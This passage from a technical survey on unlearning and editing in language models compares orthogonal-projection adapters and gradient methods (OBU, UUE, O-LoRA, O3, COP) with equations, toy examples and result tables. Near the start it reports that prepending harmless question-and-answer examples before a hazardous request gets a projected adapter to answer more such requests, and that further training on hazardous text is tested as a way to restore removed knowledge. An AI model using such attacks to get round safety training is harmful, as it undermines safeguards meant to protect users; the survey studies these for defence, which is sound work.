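AlphaEdit's sample of general facts may miss the knowledge most at risk. For example, someone who removes instructions for attacking computer systems wants to keep defensive security knowledge, which shares most of the vocabulary. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) therefore builds the protected span from harmless questions that match the hazardous ones. These questions come from ConceptGuard, a benchmark of 2,595 such pairs. The paper uses 2,076 pairs to build the projection and the other 519 for testing.

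Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning (OBU) collects the vectors at every token of the harmless training questions and ranks the directions by strength. It protects the strongest directions until they account for a chosen share $\tau$ of the total squared strength. The adapter receives only what remains of each vector $h$:

$$h' = Wh + \frac{\alpha}{r}AB(Ph)$$

OBU modifies the matrix that produces the attention output in the last quarter of the layers. The rank $r$ is 8 and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. OBU trains on 800 passages from the cybersecurity material of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. It uses a form of gradient ascent with a limit on the loss, so that the model doesn't drift without bound once the hazardous text has become improbable.

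With the share set to $\tau$, up to $1 - \tau$ of the squared strength of the harmless training vectors stays exposed on average. At $\tau = 0.95$, this can be 5% of the squared strength, or about 22% of a typical vector's length, since $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$. At $\tau = 0.99$, it can be 10% of the length. In the earlier sample of four common keys $(1, 0)$ and one rare key $(0, 1)$, OBU protects only the common direction at $\tau = 0.8$, so the removal goes ahead, but it protects both directions at $\tau = 0.95$, so nothing can change. AlphaEdit's cut-off of 0.01 would also protect both.

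Ronchetti reports that 8% of the dimensions in these layers hold 95% of the harmless vectors' squared strength, which leaves 92% of the dimensions for the removal. This measurement used 100 questions. In related tests, the protected share grew from 4% of the dimensions with 10 questions to 27% with 500. The room for removal also depends on how much of the hazardous text's vectors lies in the free dimensions, rather than on how many dimensions are free. If those vectors are distributed like the harmless ones, the free dimensions hold only about 5% of their squared strength, and a change restricted to those dimensions has to be about 4.5 times as large as an unrestricted one to have the same effect.

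The table shows percentages before and after training with $\tau = 0.95$. WMDP-Cyber and MMLU are multiple-choice tests on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Hazardous requests answered | WMDP-Cyber accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
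| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

On Qwen, the adapter made the model refuse far more hazardous requests but left almost all of the tested knowledge in place. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusal and doesn't erase the facts. The adapter did not have this effect on refusals in SmolLM3, which almost never refused to begin with. Only Granite lost much hazardous knowledge, and it also lost 20 points on MMLU. With stronger protection ($\tau = 0.99$), Granite scored 43.3% on MMLU, but the adapter removed less hazardous knowledge, leaving WMDP-Cyber accuracy at 33.3%.

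The evidence that OBU protects harmless knowledge is weaker than it looks, because the test on harmless questions counts any answer that isn't a refusal, right or wrong. All four models still answered at least 99.8% of these questions, but Granite scored 99.8% even after losing 20 points on MMLU. A comparison on Qwen doesn't show what knowledge the projection preserved, because an ordinary adapter without projection also lost nothing on this test, and the comparison includes no MMLU score for that adapter.

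The projected adapter is more vulnerable than the ordinary one when an attacker puts harmless question-and-answer examples before a hazardous request. Averaged over prompts with and without such examples, the model answered 10.0% of hazardous requests with projection and 1.3% without it. Ronchetti attributes this to the ordinary adapter disrupting how the model processes the harmless examples. The projected adapter did better under 100 steps of further training on hazardous text, which didn't restore WMDP-Cyber accuracy. However, accuracy had fallen by only 1.2 points before this training. That is about 24 questions, too few for a strong conclusion.

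Ronchetti also describes a version that needs no training. It subtracts the strongest hazardous directions after projection, much like the engram method. On Granite, it lowered accuracy to 31.5% on WMDP-Cyber and 41.1% on MMLU. On Qwen, it barely changed how often the model answered hazardous requests.

### A null-space adapter without a replacement answer

Wang and colleagues' method, UUE, places a square matrix $U$ after the feed-forward layers of selected blocks. $U$ starts as the identity matrix, so the adapter initially changes nothing. Detaching it later restores the original model. The projection $N$ serves the same purpose as $P$ and is computed from the feed-forward outputs $H_R$ for a retained sample, with a cut-off of 0.01.

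For each token vector $h$ in the forget set, UUE first searches for a nearby vector $a$ that makes the original answer more likely. It then aims for the opposite point, $-a$, so the operator doesn't have to choose a new answer. With $H_F$ and $A_F$ holding these vectors as columns, the adapter's change is

$$E = -(H_F + A_F)H_F^{\top}N\,(H_FH_F^{\top}N + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

The number $\lambda$ penalises large changes. A variant, UUE-L, trains two thin matrices instead and multiplies their product by $N$. Wang and colleagues point out that if $NH_F = 0$, no change of this form can affect the forget set. The target key $(1, 0)$ above is an example.

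Aiming for the opposite point causes large changes for unprotected inputs. In the running example, keys and values are equal, so the formula applies directly. With $(1, 0)$ protected, $\lambda$ close to zero and $a$ close to $h$, UUE sends the Space Needle from $(1, 1)$ to $(-1, -1)$, reversing "is a tower" along with "is in Seattle". It also moves the rare key $(0, 1)$ to $(-2, -1)$, a shift of 2.8, compared with 1 for the projected edit.

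On TOFU, Wang and colleagues measured ROUGE-L, the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the reference answer. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B after they removed knowledge of 5% of the fictional authors.

| Model | Overlap on forgotten authors | Overlap on retained material |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Retrained without the forgotten authors | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| UUE | 0.48 | 0.89 |
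| UUE-L | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Refusal training | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.65 |

UUE is only slightly better than refusal training here. Its lead is much larger on the smaller Phi-1.5, where it scored 0.40 on forgotten material and 0.91 on retained material, against 0.65 and 0.72 for refusal training. UUE's outputs still differed significantly from those of the retrained model, with a p-value of about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ for Llama-2. Some answers were also garbled, such as "I can't reliably the birthplace" in reply to a question about where an author was born.

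The WMDP results show more damage. On Zephyr-7B, UUE lowered accuracy from 64.5% to 37.0% in biology and from 44.5% to 33.8% in cybersecurity. It also lowered MMLU accuracy from 60.8% to 48.7%. The retained sample for this test was general Wikipedia text, while Wang and colleagues say their MMLU evaluation focused on topics similar to the hazardous fields. On the larger Yi-34B, biology accuracy fell from 75.3% to 45.2%, but MMLU accuracy fell only from 72.6% to 71.0%.

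Wang and colleagues tested how much the projection contributes to retained knowledge, which Ronchetti did not. When they replaced $N$ with the identity matrix on Phi-1.5, scores on retained material dropped substantially and forgetting didn't improve. Raising the cut-off from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered overlap on retained material from 0.923 to 0.908 with almost no gain in forgetting. Moderate cuts to the Wikipedia sample did little harm, but very small samples were harmful. This is good evidence that the projection helps, though the cut-off and sample-size tests covered only the removal of 1% of the authors from this small model.

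### Damage close to the forget set

A general sample protects the directions that ordinary text uses most, but the retained facts most at risk are those whose vectors resemble the target's. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that the wording of answers to retained examples changed more after unlearning when the examples were closer to the forget set in the model's hidden states. They also cite theoretical work that relates this damage to the similarity between a retained example and the forget set.

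Their method trains the model by reinforcement learning without projection, so the measurement doesn't show how damage is distributed after a projected change. The formula for the projected edit suggests a similar pattern, since an input's shift is proportional to $(Pk_*)\cdot x$, the overlap between its key and the free part of the target's key. AlphaEdit's results also fit this pattern. After 2,000 edits, Llama-3-8B lost 21.6 points on CounterFact's neighbours but nothing on zsRE's unrelated questions (31.9% before, 32.6% after). The two datasets differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

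Xu and colleagues respond by showing the model close examples more often during training. If $n$ is the number of examples that count as close, the example with rank $i$ by distance gets the weight

$$w_i = 1 + \beta\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength. On RWKU, this raised the score on retained neighbours from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while the forgetting scores changed by half a point or less.

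With projection, the corresponding remedy is to add close neighbours to $K_0$, as OBU does for a whole field. Weighted training can accept a little damage to one example to protect another, whereas projection removes each protected direction from the update completely. Every neighbour in $K_0$ therefore reduces the free part of the target's key, $Pk_*$, and the closest neighbours reduce it most. The example with $(1, 0.9)$ shows how quickly the required change can grow. Before editing, a user can compute $\|Pk_*\|/\|k_*\|$ with and without each neighbour, and use the formula to predict the shift in every neighbour left out. If including a neighbour makes the ratio very small, protecting it will either block the removal or transfer a larger shift to facts outside the sample.

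## Keeping successive removals apart with orthogonal adapters

Removal requests usually arrive over time, and an operator who suppresses a second fact has to keep the first one suppressed. The projections described above protect only retained knowledge. With orthogonal adapters, the operator applies the same geometry to the removals, keeping the adapter for each new request at right angles to the earlier ones in the hope that each adapter affects only its own request. Researchers use "orthogonal" for two different conditions, which protect different things.

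### Why adapters collide

Suppose that one adapter, $A_1B_1$, makes the model refuse to name the Space Needle's city, and another, $A_2B_2$, handles a later request. If the operator merges both, the layer's output for a Space Needle prompt with input $x$ is

$$Wx + A_1B_1x + A_2B_2x$$

Training for the later request used only that request's prompts, so nothing limited the last term. It may cancel the first adapter's shift, double it, or add something unrelated.

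Training a single adapter further for each request causes a different problem, because later training can change the adapter's output for earlier requests. The output of a rank-one adapter $ab^{\top}$ always lies along $a$, so if training on the second request changes $a$, the output for the first request changes too. A higher rank provides more directions, but the training doesn't reserve any of them for the first request.

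Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured both problems in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, while looking for a way to teach a model one task after another. Their remedy, O-LoRA, gives each task its own adapter and penalises overlap between adapters. The table shows the average accuracy of T5-large, an older language model, across all tasks after it had learned the last one.

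| Method | Short series of tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter, trained on each task in turn | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| A new adapter for each task, all summed | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| A separate model for each task | 70.0 | 78.1 |

Most of the improvement over a single adapter comes from giving each task its own, and the penalty adds another eight or nine points. But on LLaMA-7B, summed adapters without a penalty did worse than a single reused adapter, scoring 33.1% against 46.7%, while O-LoRA scored 76.8%. O-LoRA also did less damage to general knowledge there. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 37.5% to 33.6%, while both alternatives ended near the 25% expected from guessing.

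### Right angles at the output and at the input

Each column of $A_t$ is a direction in which the adapter can move the layer's output. O-LoRA freezes all earlier adapters and trains the new one with the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \|A_i^{\top}A_t\|^2$$

This adds up the squared dot products between the new columns and all the old ones, so it is zero only if every new column is orthogonal to every old one.

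To see why this could help, let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss on an earlier example with respect to the layer's output. A small new adapter changes that loss by about

$$\delta^{\top}A_tB_tx = (\delta^{\top}A_t)(B_tx)$$

Wang and colleagues hypothesise that the columns of the earlier adapters capture the output directions that matter for the earlier tasks. If so, the penalty pushes the factor $\delta^{\top}A_t$ towards zero. The protection for the earlier task is approximate because the formula holds only for small changes.

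The other factor, $B_t$, offers stronger protection. If $B_tx = 0$, the new adapter adds nothing to the output for $x$, however large the adapter is. The corresponding condition on two adapters is $B_iB_t^{\top} = 0$, which means every row of $B_t$ is orthogonal to every row of $B_i$.

Two pairs of rank-one adapters show the difference. In both pairs, the first adapter is

$$\Delta_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

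The second adapter meets either the output condition or the input condition, but not both:

$$\Delta_2^{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta_2^{\text{in}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table gives the shift from each adapter and their sum.

| Input | Right angles at the output | Right angles at the input |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1) | (1, 0) + (0, 0) = (1, 0) |
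| (0, 1) | (0, 0) + (0, 0) = (0, 0) | (0, 0) + (1, 0) = (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1) | (1, 0) + (1, 0) = (2, 0) |

Under the output condition, both adapters respond to $(1, 0)$. The first adapter's shift remains, but the second adds its own. If a later step rescaled the total shift to length one, the first component would fall from 1 to 0.71.

Under the input condition, the second adapter adds nothing for $(1, 0)$. The input $(1, 1)$ still triggers both adapters, and in this example their shifts add up to twice the intended size. Even if we impose both conditions, with a 1 only in the bottom right corner of $\Delta_2$, both adapters respond to $(1, 1)$.

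Mixed inputs like $(1, 1)$ are normal in a language model, where a rank-8 adapter responds to only a few of an input's many directions. If all Space Needle prompts have the vector $(1, 1)$, the first adapter can learn to recognise them by the first component alone. A second adapter that responds only to the second component then satisfies the input condition but still shifts every Space Needle prompt. To avoid shifting them, the second adapter's row has to be perpendicular to the prompts' vectors, as $(1, -1)$ is to $(1, 1)$.

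It helps to check which condition code imposes before reusing it. The original LoRA paper writes the product as $BA$, so its $A$ is on the input side. Code that follows this convention and penalises overlap between the $A$ matrices imposes the input condition, even if the accompanying paper describes the output one.

### O3's penalty

Gao and colleagues adapted O-LoRA's penalty to removal requests. Their gated system, O3, trains a single adapter further for each new request. For request $t$, it adds the penalty

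$$\lambda\,\|(A_{t-1})^{\top}A_t\|^2, \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

The penalty acts only on the output side, and Gao and colleagues deliberately leave $B$ out. It also compares each request only with the one just before. If three successive requests use the output directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, the penalty is zero each time, even though the first and third directions are identical.

Reusing the adapter also changes the penalty's effect. O-LoRA keeps the old adapter in the model alongside the new one, while O3 replaces the old matrices with new ones. If the penalty reached zero, the adapter could no longer move the output in any direction that the previous version used, so it would have to maintain the earlier suppression through new directions. This may work, because a refusal learned for one request can carry over to another, but the penalty does not ensure it.

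A small penalty also doesn't prove that the directions are nearly perpendicular, because halving $A_t$ and doubling $B_t$ cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing the adapter's effect. The same is true of O-LoRA, so an operator should compute the angles separately.

The table shows percentage accuracy after the last request for different strengths of the penalty.

| $\lambda$ | CLINC150, forgotten | CLINC150, retained | ScienceQA, forgotten | ScienceQA, retained |
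|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 21.8 | 15.3 | 90.1 |
| 0.01 | 33.8 | 54.5 | 6.3 | 90.9 |
| 0.05 | 33.9 | 80.8 | 8.3 | 91.1 |
| 0.1 | 35.0 | 97.0 | 9.3 | 91.1 |
| 0.2 | 51.2 | 98.5 | 9.9 | 91.2 |

On CLINC150, the penalty raises retained accuracy from 21.8% to 97.0%, while on ScienceQA the difference is one point. The gate must have let the adapter affect many of the retained requests in CLINC150, because otherwise accuracy on them would have stayed at the original 99.8% with or without the penalty. The penalty made the adapter less harmful to those requests.

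This is good evidence that the penalty protects retained knowledge when the gate fails, but the evidence that it keeps removals apart is weaker. On CLINC150, the penalty didn't improve forgetting at any strength, and at $\lambda = 0.2$ forgetting became much worse, as one might expect if a strong penalty pushes the adapter out of the directions used for earlier removals. On ScienceQA, even the weakest penalty improved forgetting by nine points, which fits better with the idea that the penalty keeps removals apart.

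### How many removals fit

Rahulamathavan, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA*, impose the input condition exactly. In the notation used here, the adapter for request $k$ is

$$\Delta_k = A_kB_kP_{k-1}$$

where $P_{k-1}$ removes the input directions that earlier adapters already use. After each request, a singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the $r$ strongest input directions of $\Delta_k$. With these as the columns of $U_k$, the projection becomes $P_k = P_{k-1} - U_kU_k^{\top}$. The adapters are subtractive, and the operator subtracts them all from the original weights.

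The projection is active throughout training. Applying it afterwards would be simpler, but it would discard part of what the adapter had learned, possibly the part needed for the removal. With the projection built in, the adapter learns to use only the directions that are still free.

The main experiment used ResNet-20, an image classifier that sorts pictures into 100 classes with 60.39% accuracy. Rahulamathavan and colleagues changed only its last layer, which has 64 inputs, and removed up to 30 classes one at a time with rank-4 adapters. The table shows percentage accuracy when they subtracted the adapters at full strength.

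| Classes removed | Plain merging, retained | Plain merging, forgotten | Constrained, retained | Constrained, forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.78 | 0.00 | 58.02 | 33.80 |
| 10 | 37.58 | 1.20 | 57.19 | 48.40 |
| 20 | 25.19 | 0.25 | 58.23 | 48.00 |
| 30 | 12.74 | 0.77 | 58.06 | 53.83 |

Plain merging removes the classes but ruins the classifier. The constrained method keeps the classifier almost intact, but after 30 requests it still recognises 53.83% of the "forgotten" pictures, only about four points less than for the retained ones. These figures don't support Rahulamathavan and colleagues' claim of strong unlearning. High accuracy on retained classes isn't evidence of unlearning either, because a method that did nothing would also achieve it.

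Part of the explanation is a lack of room. Each adapter of rank $r$ takes up $r$ perpendicular input directions, and a layer with $m$ inputs has only $m$ of them. The number $N$ of separate requests therefore satisfies

$$N \leq \frac{m}{r}$$

For the classifier, this gives $64/4 = 16$, so 30 requests could not fit. A language model with 4,096 inputs per layer and adapters of rank 8 can fit $4096/8 = 512$ requests. The limit applies to the number of requests, and one request can cover many facts.

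The experiment agrees with the bound only roughly. Rahulamathavan and colleagues report that the free space stopped shrinking at around request 16 with about 23 dimensions left, but sixteen adapters of rank 4 should have used all 64. They don't explain the difference. One possible cause is the update rule, since subtracting $U_kU_k^{\top}$ gives a valid projection only if the new directions lie entirely within the free space.

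Forgetting also fails well before the layer is full. After ten requests, at least 24 of the 64 dimensions should still have been free, but accuracy on the classes meant to be forgotten was 48.4%. As with protecting retained knowledge, the number of free directions matters less than how much of the new request's input lies in them. If the directions were random, an average share of $1 - kr/m$ of the input's squared length would remain free after $k$ requests. The smallest sufficient change would then be about 1.4 times as large as without the restriction when half the directions are taken, and 3.2 times as large when 90% are.

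Real inputs are not random, which makes the problem worse. If forget sets were as concentrated as Ronchetti's harmless prompts, they would lie mostly in 8% of the dimensions. That is about 328 of 4,096 input dimensions, which 41 adapters of rank 8 could use up. Protecting $s$ retained directions by projection lowers the limit further, to $(m - s)/r$, while a smaller rank raises it. O-LoRA lost little at low rank, scoring 73.0% at rank 2 and 74.2% at rank 16 on the smaller T5-base, but a removal with many paraphrases may not be as simple as those classification tasks.

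### Projecting gradients instead of adapters

The example with $(1, 1)$ suggests protecting the earlier prompts' own vectors. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, do this with a method called COP, which trains the model's weights directly and needs no adapter. After each request, COP collects the input vectors that the forget set produces at every layer and adds their strongest directions to a stored matrix $V$ with perpendicular columns. During the next request, it replaces the gradient $G$ by

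$$\tilde{G} = G(I - VV^{\top})$$

As with the earlier projections, a plain gradient step then leaves the layer's output unchanged for any input in the span of $V$. The projection also applies to the gradient from retained data, because training on that data could bring back a removed answer. It also blocks further forgetting of old requests, because Belieni and colleagues regard an old removal as complete, and pushing it further would only damage more retained knowledge.

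They prove that the model's output on an earlier prompt stays exactly the same through any number of later requests, under three conditions:

- The projection must apply to the final weight change, because optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient and can move it out of the permitted directions.
- Training must not change anything except projected weight matrices.
- Every input vector that the prompt produces, at every layer, must lie in the protected span.

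They acknowledge that their experiments don't fully meet any of these conditions. They used AdamW after the projection, left some parameters unprojected and stored at most 256 directions per request and layer. Even if the conditions were met, the guarantee would not cover paraphrases outside the forget set.

The experiments on TOFU removed ten fictional authors in five requests. The table shows the results after the last request, without and with COP. Utility combines several scores on retained knowledge, and overlap compares the model's answers with the removed ones.

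| Training objective | Utility, 1B model | Overlap, 1B model | Utility, 3B model | Overlap, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.599 | 0.83 | 0.667 | 0.93 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.159 → 0.461 | 0.17 → 0.34 | 0.224 → 0.566 | 0.07 → 0.38 |
| NPO | 0.496 → 0.532 | 0.32 → 0.30 | 0.456 → 0.571 | 0.21 → 0.33 |
| SimNPO, a simpler NPO | 0.463 → 0.517 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.554 → 0.600 | 0.36 → 0.38 |
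| Refusal | 0.037 → 0.465 | 0.02 → 0.10 | 0.056 → 0.477 | 0.03 → 0.04 |

COP preserves utility with every objective. With refusal training, the gain is very large and forgetting is only slightly weaker. With gradient ascent, COP also leaves more of the targeted knowledge in the model, though the low overlap without COP came from a model that had largely stopped working. On RWKU, COP raised SimNPO's final utility from 0.620 to 0.720 with similar forgetting. These are single runs with five requests, and the forgetting scores pool all requests, so they can't show whether the first removal lasted.

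COP runs out of room sooner than rank-8 adapters do. The hidden states of the 1B model have 2,048 dimensions, so eight requests using their full allowance of 256 directions each would fill a layer of that width. A smaller allowance leaves room for more requests but protects each one less. In tests with 16, 64 and 256 directions, utility rose with the allowance, while extraction strength, a measure of how easily the removed answers come back, hardly changed. Five requests are too few to show what happens when the space runs out.

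Belieni and colleagues also retested O3. On TOFU it preserved utility almost perfectly, but the models still predicted 84% to 91% of the removed answers' tokens correctly when given the preceding ones. They attribute this to prompts that the detector missed. On RWKU it suppressed the answers, but utility fell from 0.497 before any removal to 0.062. They also tested Wuerkaixi and colleagues' method, which steers each request towards different parameters. With this method, utility on TOFU fell to 0.04 or less. Every prompt passes through the whole network, so changing different weights for each request doesn't confine the effects to different prompts.

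*Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual LLM Unlearning* introduces ONPO, which stores gradients from earlier requests instead of input vectors and projects each NPO update away from the span of those gradients. In the paper's TOFU experiments, ONPO balanced forgetting and utility better than gradient ascent or plain NPO. Its constraint is weaker than COP's because a gradient averages over a forget set. An update can raise the loss on one old prompt and lower it on another by the same amount and still be orthogonal to that average. Gradients also take more storage. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a full gradient has nearly 17 million entries, while an input vector has 4,096.

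Two other methods project the hidden states. *FG-OrIU*, designed for vision models, separates the features of forgotten and remaining classes and also projects the gradients, so that later updates don't reintroduce what an earlier one removed. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) does something similar in language models. It addresses the risk that later removals restore some of the parameters that earlier ones changed, and with them the forgotten knowledge.

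### Strict or soft right angles

Strict orthogonality assumes that removal requests have nothing to share. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Orthogonal Low-Rank Adaptation for Knowledge Sharing*, dispute this for ordinary tasks, observing that better-performing models have stronger connections between tasks. Their method, ASO-LoRA, estimates how similar two tasks are and uses that estimate to guide a soft form of orthogonality between the tasks' adapters. They report better results than earlier methods on T5-large and LLaMA2-7B.

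For removals, there is a similar argument about the input side. Suppose that the first adapter responds to the direction $(1, 0)$ and that the second request has the key $(0.8, 0.6)$. The second adapter needs a row $b$ whose product with this key is 1. A strict rule forces $b = (0, 1.67)$. A soft rule minimises

$$\|b\|^2 + \mu\,b_1^2$$

where $b_1$ is the first entry of $b$ and $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty.

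| $\mu$ | Row $b$ | Response to the first request, $(1, 0)$ | Length of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0.59, 0.88) | 0.59 | 1.06 |
| 9 | (0.19, 1.42) | 0.19 | 1.43 |
| strict | (0, 1.67) | 0 | 1.67 |

A soft penalty allows some interference in exchange for a smaller change, much as ROME's covariance term does compared with a null-space constraint. The choice between a strict rule and a soft one matters most when requests are related. If the second request concerns the Space Needle's street address, its key may also be $(1, 0)$. The strict rule then makes the removal impossible at this layer, while the soft rule allows it but changes the response to the earlier request. That change may be harmless if both adapters are trained to produce a refusal.

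Shared refusals are another reason not to require orthogonality on the output side. "I don't know" is a suitable output for both requests, so training tends to push both adapters to move the output in the same direction, which O-LoRA penalizes. Ordinary tasks with different answers don't have this problem. For removals, it therefore seems better to require orthogonal input directions for unrelated requests but let their output directions overlap, though none of the experiments above compares the two conditions on the same language model.

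### Do orthogonal adapters behave independently?

Many studies measure orthogonality by the cosine between two weight changes, which is zero when they are perpendicular as long lists of numbers. For the rank-one adapters above, the cosine's numerator is

$$(a_1 \cdot a_2)(b_1 \cdot b_2)$$

The cosine is zero if either the outputs or the inputs are perpendicular, so a zero cosine doesn't show which condition holds. Both pairs in the example have a cosine of zero.

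Near-zero cosines also arise without any penalty. *Mostly Reading* (2026) compared adapters trained separately on different documents and found a mean cosine of 0.0066 over 11,175 pairs, with no pair above 0.013. Two adapters given identical gradients but different random starting points would have a cosine of about 0.0018. Adapters that learn the same thing can therefore look almost orthogonal because there are so many dimensions.

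Perpendicular changes can even use all the same weights. The rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular, but both are nonzero in every position. *Is Parameter Collision Hindering Continual Learning in LLMs?* (2024) calls such overlap a collision and found many collisions between O-LoRA's adapters. The paper's method, N-LoRA, reduces them and reached 58.2% accuracy on T5-large, compared with 48.5% for O-LoRA. But avoiding collisions doesn't make adapters independent either. In both pairs of rank-one adapters above, the two matrices have no nonzero entries in the same position, yet both adapters respond to $(1, 1)$.

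Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, tested the behaviour directly in SDXL, an image generator. They trained 30 adapters, each for one object or animal, and merged them in pairs. A random mask assigned each output coordinate to at most one of the two adapters, so their outputs were exactly perpendicular for every input. A control condition used random masks that could overlap, to separate any benefit of orthogonality from the effect of masking.

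Five participants judged which images showed both concepts better. They preferred the perpendicular version to the control in 52.7% of cases, close to an even split, and preferred plain merging to the perpendicular version in 81.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the second result to the loss of image quality from masking, and conclude that perpendicular outputs alone don't keep concepts apart. The study concerns combining concepts in images rather than removing facts from text, but it tests the strictest form of the output condition, and O3 applies its penalty on the output side.

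Other evidence favours orthogonality. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that the accuracy of merged adapters in an image model drops significantly as they become less orthogonal. O-LoRA's penalty also reduced how much a new task changed the loss and hidden states on earlier tasks. Orthogonality can thus reduce interference on average, but it does not make adapters independent.

An operator can test directly whether removals are independent by attaching each adapter alone and asking the questions from every removal request. An independent adapter changes only the answers to its own request's questions. The operator then merges all the adapters and checks whether each request's answers match those given with its adapter alone. For ten requests, this takes ten runs with the separate adapters and one with the merged model. Unlike a cosine, the test also reveals inputs that trigger several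 adapters at once.

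## Choosing between a weight edit and an adapter

A merged adapter is a change to $W$, just like an edit. The choice between them therefore depends on which method computes a better change, and on whether the operator wants to merge the adapter at all. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) notes that researchers have largely studied unlearning separately from editing. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 do compare editing methods with unlearning baselines on the same benchmarks, but their rankings conflict.

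### Refusals as the edit target

Li and colleagues tested five editing methods with a refusal as the new answer and compared them with four training-based methods: gradient ascent, gradient difference (gradient ascent plus ordinary training on retained data), a variant that keeps predictions on retained data close to the original predictions, and training on both refusals and retained data.

Li and colleagues tested two kinds of knowledge. The world facts come from 217 TOFU questions about real authors and general knowledge. The models had learned these facts in pretraining, their initial training on a huge body of text. The contracts come from PISTOL, a set of 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts, which the researchers taught the models by fine-tuning. Each run removed 40 world facts or 20 contract answers. The table shows how much of the correct answer's wording appears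 in the model's answer, first for forgotten and then for retained questions.

| Method | World facts, Llama-2-7B | World facts, Mistral-7B | Contracts, Llama-2-7B | Contracts, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.69 | 0.27 / 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.76 |
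| Refusal training | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.03 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.06 |
| ROME | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| GRACE | 0.65 / 0.82 | 0.93 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.94 | 0.05 / 0.36 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.12 |

Li and colleagues rank the methods by subtracting a model's score on the knowledge it should forget from its score on the knowledge it should keep, then adding 1. A perfect removal gets 2, while a model that forgot nothing or stopped working gets about 1. Their conclusion that AlphaEdit and WISE beat every trained method on pretrained knowledge is true for Llama-2, where AlphaEdit scores 1.61, WISE 1.48 and gradient difference 1.32. But on Mistral, gradient difference leads with 1.52, ahead of AlphaEdit at 1.40 and WISE at 1.08. AlphaEdit leads again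 on the newer Llama-3.1-8B, but scores only 1.33 because the model still produces about half of the wording it was supposed to forget.

On the contracts, the best training method beats both editing methods with either model. Li and colleagues suggest that models store pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge differently, but AlphaEdit's low retained scores (0.25 and 0.12) may simply be due to its projection, which protects directions found in Wikipedia text, and that text contains no invented contracts. When Li and colleagues removed 40 contract answers from Llama-2, overlap on the other contracts fell to 0.01, while overlap on world facts was still 0.73. Mistral lost both, so the choice of text can't be the whole explanation. To save computing power, Li and colleagues also estimated the covariance from a sample of 1,000, whereas Fang and colleagues used 100,000 facts. The smaller sample may have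 weakened the protection further.

Gradient difference had an advantage too, since it trained on retained data and the editing methods did not.

### Edits stored beside the model

GRACE and WISE are called model edits, but they work much like gated adapters. GRACE leaves the model's weights unchanged and keeps a codebook of keys and values. When a hidden state matches a stored key, the corresponding value replaces the layer's normal output. WISE writes its edits into a separate set of weights, called side memory, and retrieves them for relevant prompts. A related method, MELO, is even closer to O3. According to *SCAN* (2026), MELO uses a vector database to decide which LoRA blocks to switch on.

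GRACE and WISE use a gate to decide which inputs an edit affects. This protects other knowledge but can miss reworded questions. GRACE did no harm to retained knowledge but removed very little. When questions were reworded, its overlap on the world facts it was meant to forget was 0.80, almost the original level, probably because its codebook responds only to inputs very close to the stored ones. WISE covers more wordings, though rewording still raised its overlap on Llama-2 from 0.28 to 0.46. With AlphaEdit, which changes the weights for every input, overlap rose only from 0.08 to 0.14.

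### Tailored refusals and merged queries

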